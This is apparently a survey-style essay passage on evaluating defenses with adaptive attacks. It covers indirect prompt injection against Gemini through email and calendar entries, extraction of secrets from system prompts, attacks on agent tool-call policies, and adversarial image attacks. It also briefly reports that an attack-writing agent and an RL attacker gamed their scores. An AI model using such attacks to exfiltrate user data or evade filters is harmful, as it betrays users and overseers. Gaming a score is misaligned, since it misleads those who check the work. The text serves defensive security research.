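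Reinforcement learning has the same problem with objectives as PGD. In the StruQ test, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was little evidence of whether the defense worked. Nasr and colleagues checked every attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely exploited the scoring.

### People against the automated search

The competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while the competitors together succeeded on all of them. Nasr and colleagues take this as evidence that automated attacks can't yet replace people.

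The comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Giving the search several independent runs would make the comparison fairer.

The share of submissions that worked is a poor guide to how well a defense held up against people, because the prizes rewarded the shortest successful prompt, and people who had found one attack kept submitting shorter versions of it. On four of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting than without it, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Spotlighting made the models weaker.

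### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

A few months earlier, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had compared attacks made with and without a defense in place. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry to make Gemini send them private information from the user's conversation. The researchers measured success on 500 invented conversations not used to develop the attack.

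Two of their attacks, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, use output probabilities. They call this grey-box access, though Nasr and colleagues would call it black-box access with scores. In preliminary tests, Beam Search was more efficient than GCG at finding text that worked across different conversations, so they stopped testing GCG. The third attack, TAP, uses only the reply.

TAP needed a more informative objective than success or failure. If one attempt produces an ordinary summary and another produces the right tool call without the private information, both count as failures, even though the second is closer to success. Shi and colleagues first asked a language model to rate the replies, but it had difficulty ranking them, so they instead measured how many edits would turn each reply into the tool call they wanted.

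"Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections" tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0. The non-adaptive attacks were developed on the undefended model and then tried on the defended one. The adaptive attacks were developed with the defense in place, so the search for each attack could respond to the defense's effects. The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the non-adaptive ones in 16 of 24 combinations of defense and attack.

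In the other eight, the attacks made without the defense did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search a noisy or uneven objective, a problem much like gradient masking. Evidently, this problem can also affect attacks that don't use gradients. As with images, a tester should keep the better of the two results.

They then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks against earlier versions. On 1,799 prompts developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks, which they developed on Gemini 2.5 itself, gave a more mixed picture:

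| Scenario and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training clearly helped in most cases, but TAP still succeeded almost every time in the calendar scenario. This may be partly because the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The 18% and 94.6% aren't directly comparable, since the first is an average over many prompts and several tools, while the second is the success rate of the best attack in one scenario. But the 18% alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was.

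One simple defense did well even in the adaptive test. Ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues caution that this defense probably suits their simple scenarios too well. It could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

### An attacker that only reacts

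In April 2026, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reported on an attacker that worked from replies alone. Researchers from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, put three secrets in a system prompt and tested nine configurations, including one with no defense. In each round, a language model wrote ten attacks, then used the best ones and the defender's replies to write the next ten. It had a library of more than 40 general strategies but was not told which defense it faced.

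The number of rounds mattered a lot. Repeating the security rules before and after the user's text allowed only trivial leaks in the first 25 rounds, but the attacker extracted secrets in round 277. Screening the input failed in round 39, and telling the model never to reveal credentials failed in round 49.

The only configurations that never leaked had an output filter, a program that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The researchers count 15,000 attacks on these configurations without a leak, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

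The filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test for leaks, like the filter, searched for exact matches. A reply that got past the filter was therefore very unlikely to count as a leak. An encoded or reworded secret would have escaped both, as the researchers acknowledge. The same scoring guided the attacker, which would have discarded such a reply as a failure. An attacker who knew how the filter worked would have chosen a different objective.

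The researchers also conclude that only the output filter is reliable, but one of their results is more encouraging for the other defenses. When they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and revealing even one secret would have scored 0.30, so the combination protected all three secrets for 500 rounds, at least from exact copying.

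### An attacker that knows the design but doesn't search

Some defenses for AI agents check actions instead of text. A program outside the model compares each tool call with a policy and blocks any call the policy doesn't allow. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defenses, in which the agent plans its actions before reading untrusted text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

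*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., June 2026) proposed a protocol for testing defenses that check an agent's actions. The attacker knows the policy and should try several approaches, such as optimizing text against the deployed checks, disguising where information came from, and persuading the user to approve a harmful action. Testers should also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much extra computation the defense needs.

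They first applied the protocol to Progent, which checks tool calls against fixed rules but lets a language model write and update those rules. Their adaptive attack targeted that language model by presenting the harmful action as a routine, approved step. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Success rates are averages over three runs:

| Application | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
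|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attacker knew the design but used a single hand-written template and did not adjust it in response to replies. The template did worse on average than the standard attack, which usually means an adaptive attack needs more work. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording meant to get past the policy model also made the agent less likely to comply. The attacker could have searched for wording that worked on both.

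The 2.6% is therefore weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. The workspace tasks also lower every average, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defense. Progent's developers had reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks, using a stronger model. Those rates support the result, but an attacker who uses only permitted actions might still succeed. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The June results are preliminary and come from a company developing similar defenses.

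*AttriGuard* (2026) gives its attacker a written description of the defense and a summary of the defense's visible behavior, such as which tool calls it blocks. The attacker can then make 200 attempts per case but never sees the model's internal values.

### Do real attackers get this much feedback?

A defender might object that real attackers rarely get hundreds of attempts and almost never see a detector's confidence score. Someone who plants instructions in an email usually can't watch the recipient's AI agent read it. Providers can also limit queries and suspend suspicious accounts. Shi and colleagues deliberately left such controls out of their tests.

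Nasr and colleagues reply that they are testing whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break, so they give the attacker plenty of computing power, as security researchers normally do. They also point out that human attackers succeeded with limited information about the system.

Their results are a fairly good answer to the part of the objection about query budgets. In the search tests, the median successful attack took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense, well below the limit of 800. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed. Shi and colleagues usually needed more queries, but building a highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash still cost less than $10.

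An attacker can also get feedback without seeing the victim's screen. They can practice on the same product with their own account, then send the victim only the version of the attack that works best. The Gemini tests measured this kind of attack, since the final text had to work on conversations the attacker hadn't seen. Anyone can download PromptGuard and the Protect AI detector, run them, and read their scores. The objection is stronger for Model Armor, which is proprietary, and for a company's private agent with tools and instructions that outsiders can't copy.

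*CoER* (2026) measured how much feedback helps during an attack. A language model trained to write injections had up to three attempts against an undefended Qwen3.5-9B agent. It succeeded 38.75% of the time when it could see what its earlier attempts had done and 29.57% when it couldn't, so most of the successes didn't depend on feedback. The difference could well be larger with more than three attempts.

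Several recent papers address the objection by reporting success at different budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares jailbreaks by the share of requests each one breaks within the same number of calls to the target model, and *AutoPI* (2026) does something similar for prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks at 150 queries but 66% at the maximum budget, so a single figure without a budget would have been hard to interpret.

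Narisetty and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5. Adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others. A provider who can limit attackers to one attempt could reasonably quote the 4.7%, but the higher figures are more relevant if attackers can keep trying or open new accounts.

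## Can adaptation be automated, and can a reader check for it?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defense. They based this on the thirteen defenses they had broken, because no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They found six recurring themes in their attacks, and even the most common, attacking the whole defense or something close to it, applied to only seven of the thirteen.

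This is good evidence that no fixed attack is enough. It doesn't rule out a program that chooses a suitable attack for each defense, and about a year later other researchers had built one.

### A program that searches for attacks

People tend to build adaptive attacks from the same few parts. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, collected these parts into a search space with three components:

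- **Attack algorithms and their settings.** There are eight algorithms, including PGD, C&W and Square Attack, with options such as the number of steps, random starts and EOT.
- **Changes to the network.** The program can delete any layer whose input and output have the same size. It can also apply BPDA to a layer, using either "no change" or one of two small trained networks as the stand-in.
- **Losses.** The program can choose among several formulas, apply them to logits or probabilities, and aim for any wrong label or a specific one. One option matches the logits of an ordinary picture, the idea that broke "The Odds are Odd".

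The program first tries the possible changes to the network with Auto-PGD to find a version that is easier to attack. It then tests 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 pictures, the best 16 on 200 and the best four on 400, and keeps the winner. It repeats this search on the pictures where the winner failed, until it has three attacks to run in order. The program uses the altered network only to make the attack pictures, and it counts a picture as a success only if the real defended model gets it wrong.

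Yao and colleagues compared the program on 24 defended models with AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every model. On ten of the models, the program fooled the defense on an additional 3 to 51 percent of pictures. On the other 14, the results were similar, though the program did worse on three, by at most 0.37 points. On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, where there was little to adapt to, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack did.

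Yao and colleagues took the parts from published attacks, so the program might only have rediscovered known ways of breaking these defenses. They therefore compared it with three attacks that people had designed and that the program couldn't simply copy:

| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Under the program's attacks | Under the attack people designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues' detector | 77.6% | 39.5% | 31.6% |
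| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

When the program could use eight attacks on the first detector instead of three, accuracy fell to 26.9%, below what the detector's designers had achieved. On the other two defenses, the program nearly matched the human result.

Choosing a stand-in for BPDA would normally take some thought, but the program can find the right one by trying them all, without needing to explain why it suits a particular defense. On thermometer encoding, "no change" left 18.5% accuracy, while the larger of the two trained networks left 3.7%. On JPEG compression, "no change" worked best.

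The program's results still depend on how long it can run. On a k-Winners-Take-All model with perturbations limited to 4/255, its attack left 63.6% accuracy and took less than two hours. When each attack was allowed up to 30 seconds per image, it left 17.7% and took 38 hours. Yao and colleagues say they have automated the trial and error, but that people still have to invent new kinds of attack.

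### Agents that read the defense's code

A language-model agent can read a defense's code and write an attack for it, so it isn't limited to a preset list of attack components. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents do this. They filtered several hundred thousand papers down to 46 defense papers whose code they could run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses from a course on evaluating robustness. These use the same kinds of ideas, but their code was written to be easy to study.

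The agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the defended model, a perturbation limit and 1,000 pictures, and it must return altered pictures. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on clean pictures. The table combines results from March 2025 with newer ones that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, published that July:

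| Agent | Course defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the gap between the two columns comes from the difficulty of working with research code. The March version splits the task into four steps for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent got 31 of the 51 research defenses to run in the required form, computed gradients through 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had attacked anything. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written in an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

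The later failures are more relevant to the 2020 claim. When a defense obfuscated its gradients so that following them didn't produce a successful attack, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it replaced the gradient of the part causing the problem with the gradient of the sum of the pixels, which has nothing to do with the label. Giving the agent the published attack on a defense didn't help much.

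A score of 100% may not be possible. Mądry and colleagues' network kept just over half of its clean accuracy under their 20-step attack, so if no stronger attack exists, it wouldn't count as broken. Newer models have replaced every agent in the table and would probably do better.

*Claudini* (2026) is a more recent attempt with a different task, in which agents write attack algorithms for language models. Each agent received more than 30 published attacks, most of them related to GCG, and a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agent wrote a variation, tested it, and used the result to plan the next one. All the attacks need the target model's weights.

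The agents' attacks did better than the published ones on two targets. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open-weight model that judges whether messages are safe. The best new attack got it to pass 80% of 40 harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published attack. On the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign, the best new attacks succeeded every time, while the best published attack reached 82% even with tuned settings. The second test covered only 50 instructions and one fixed word that the model had to print.

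The researchers call this an automated form of adaptive attack, a description that fits the safeguard result better than the SecAlign one. The agents developed the attacks used against SecAlign on three unrelated models, with random strings as targets, so those are strong general-purpose attacks that weren't designed for SecAlign. In the safeguard test, the agent did work on the target model, but the researchers had already chosen the output the attack should force, and choosing the objective is often the hardest part of adapting to a defense.

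The agents also needed supervision. After running out of real improvements, one agent began gaming its score, for example by making the attack string longer than the rules allowed. Most of the real progress came from recombining published attacks and tuning their settings.

The 2020 claim is now too strong if taken literally. Yao and colleagues' program tailored attacks to individual defenses, and agents have broken some research defenses without help. Tramèr and Carlini, who both made the 2020 claim, also helped create *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well adaptation can be automated. But each defense may still need a different attack, which was the reason they gave in 2020. Automation makes that attack easier to find. When a program or agent fails, the defense may be robust, or the search may not have included the right attack.

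*Claudini* proposes that any credible defense should at least survive attacks like these. That seems reasonable, as long as designers don't treat survival as proof of robustness.

### The attack or the way someone chose it

Automated search makes it harder to say what "adaptive" means. The program's best attack on Hu and colleagues' detector was a fairly weak version of PGD. It got past the detector because it didn't make the classifier suspiciously confident, but Yao and colleagues worked this out only afterwards. If an adaptive attack requires someone to reason about the defense in advance, this one doesn't qualify. Yet the program chose it from many candidates because it worked on that particular detector.

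"Adaptive" makes more sense as a description of how someone chose the attack, whether by reasoning or by trial. A useful test is whether the tester would have ended up with a different attack if the defense had worked differently. Someone who runs default PGD on everything would have used the same attack. Yao and colleagues would have ended up with a different one, since their program picks different stand-ins for thermometer encoding and JPEG compression. *Claudini*'s attacks on SecAlign would not have changed, because the algorithms were finished before anyone ran them on SecAlign.

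This also explains why an attack adapted to one version of a defense isn't automatically adapted to the next. It is also why Athalye and colleagues compared a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data. Suppose a developer tries ten variants of a defense, none of them robust at all, and runs the same short attack on each. The attack suits some variants better than others, so the measured accuracies range from 5% to 60%. The developer keeps the variant that scored 60%, which did best only because the attack suits it least. A new attack designed for that variant could show that it isn't robust.

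SABRE shows why the new attack may have to be quite different. Carlini broke its first version by removing BPDA and its second by putting it back.

A new attack is an imperfect match for test data because it gives only an upper bound on robustness, and how tight that bound is depends on the attacker's skill. Test data give a fair estimate of accuracy no matter who runs the test.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests each defense with an attacker that refines every malicious web page using that defense's replies. The attacker reuses nothing it learned on one defense against another, which keeps the comparison between defenses fair. But real attackers would reuse whatever had worked before, so they might do better.

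### Is the label too vague to be useful?

One objection is that "adaptive" has no clear boundary. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes adaptive attacks as a threat model in which the attacker knows the defense method. An attacker who reads the defense paper and then runs default PGD would meet that description.

Another part of the objection is that a tester can never adapt enough. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as necessary finding the best attack. No evaluator can be that thorough, so a critic can dismiss any failed attack as not adaptive enough.

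*EVOMAL* (2026) tests a protective prompt meant to keep coding agents from poisoning themselves with malicious text. The original attack succeeded 41.8% of the time without the prompt and 0.7% with it. *EVOMAL* also tests several rewrites of the attack meant to get around the prompt. Four of them succeeded about 29% to 35% of the time without the prompt, but none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time with it. *EVOMAL* calls these tests adaptive but leaves open what a "fully adaptive attacker" could do by extracting the prompt and optimizing an attack against it. The boundary between adaptive and fully adaptive attacks isn't obvious.

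Readers can examine the argument that connects the attack to the defense without settling this, because its claims could be wrong. One of the rewritten attacks in *EVOMAL* changed every name that the protective prompt mentions, to test whether the prompt worked only by recognizing those names. The attack succeeded 1.3% of the time, which suggests that the prompt doesn't rely on the names alone. Nobody tested whether a search against the exact prompt would work, and a reader can see that gap whatever the tests are called.

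This deals with the vagueness better than with the lack of a stopping point. A tester can show that one attack has converged, for example by doubling the number of steps and getting the same result. The 2019 guidelines also suggest trying a new attack on defenses already known to be broken, to confirm that the attack works. After testing every suspected reason for an attack's failure, a tester can reasonably stop, though no amount of testing rules out a reason that nobody suspected.

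Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating such checks as a formula. They call the items on their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defenses probably pass all of them, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, fails at least one.

### What a reader can look for

An evaluation with a well-adapted attack should normally contain three kinds of evidence.

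1. **A reason why standard attacks fail, or why they should work.** The reason should name a part of the defense and what it does to the attack, such as "the rounding step makes the gradient zero". "The model is robust" isn't a reason, because it is what the evaluation is supposed to establish. If the defense has nothing that would obstruct a standard attack, the tester should say so and explain how they checked.

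2. **An objective that covers every component.** A reader can list the parts of the defense that could stop an attack and look for each one in the objective. Leaving a part out is fine if the attack gets past it anyway, as happened with Li and colleagues' detector. Successes must always be counted on the complete defense, however. In the web-agent benchmark, for example, an attack on a defense that raises alarms counts only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm.

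3. **Better results than an oblivious attack.** If knowing about the defense barely helps, the adaptation was probably poor, as with the designers' own attack on Mixup Inference. Testers should make the comparison picture by picture, because an adaptive attack can break more pictures overall and still miss some that the oblivious one breaks. Those misses point to a problem with the adaptive attack.

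An attack can meet all three conditions and still be far from the best attack. The conditions make it easier to find out what went wrong if someone later breaks the defense.

### Three invented evaluations

A defense rounds each color value to one of 32 levels before classifying the picture. The designers gave the attacker all the weights and code, and ran PGD through the whole defense with perturbations limited to 8/255. Accuracy was 90% on clean pictures and 88% under attack, with either 20 or 200 steps. Random noise of the same size also reduced accuracy to 88%. The designers concluded that the defense is robust and that their attack converged.

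This evaluation is white-box but not adaptive, because the designers ran a standard attack without considering how rounding affects it. Rounding makes the gradient zero, so PGD never moves from its random starting point and does only as much damage as random noise. Extra steps can't change that, so the apparent convergence is not evidence of robustness. The designers also didn't try adversarial pictures made on the classifier without rounding, which would probably have exposed the problem. The 88% is a valid upper bound on accuracy under attack, but the true accuracy could be close to zero. BPDA would be the obvious attack to try next.

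An online classifier takes five random crops of each picture, classifies them and returns the most common label. The testers know this design, but they don't have the model's weights and see only the final label. They start with 100 pictures that the service normally gets right. Altered versions crafted against a public classifier fool the service on 15 pictures, and a standard decision-based attack with 20,000 queries per picture fools it on 22.

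The testers notice that near the boundary between two labels, the answer changes from one query to the next, so the attack misjudges where the boundary is. They change the attack to send each picture 15 times and use the most common answer, while keeping the total at 20,000 queries. It now succeeds on 64 pictures. They count a success only if the service mislabels the picture in at least nine of ten new runs.

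This evaluation is adaptive but not white-box. The testers identified what was obstructing the standard attack and changed the attack to deal with it. They search on the label returned by the whole service, so the attack's objective accounts for every part of it. Both decision-based attacks used the same number of queries, so extra queries can't explain the improvement. The service's robust accuracy is at most 36% by this measure. Someone with the weights could use EOT and might well lower it further, so the result wouldn't show that the service keeps 36% accuracy against a white-box attacker.

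A detector compresses each picture and rejects it if compression changes any of the classifier's logits by more than 2. The testers have all the weights and code. They start with 100 pictures that the system accepts and labels correctly. Running PGD against the classifier alone makes it mislabel all 100, but the detector accepts only 6 of the altered pictures.

The testers suggest that these pictures are easy to detect because the attack's objective has no term for surviving compression. They write a new objective with one term for the wrong label and another for the change in the logits, and each term stops counting once its condition is met. They use BPDA for the compression step. The attack succeeds on 81 pictures after 500 steps, including the 6 from before, and on 82 after 1,000 steps.

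This evaluation is both white-box and adaptive. The testers explain why the oblivious attack failed, and their objective covers both the classifier and the detector. The jump from 6 successes to 81 supports their explanation, but they changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change mattered. Robust accuracy is at most 18%. Doubling the steps added only one success, so running the same attack for longer probably wouldn't lower that bound much, but a different objective or a better stand-in for the compression might.
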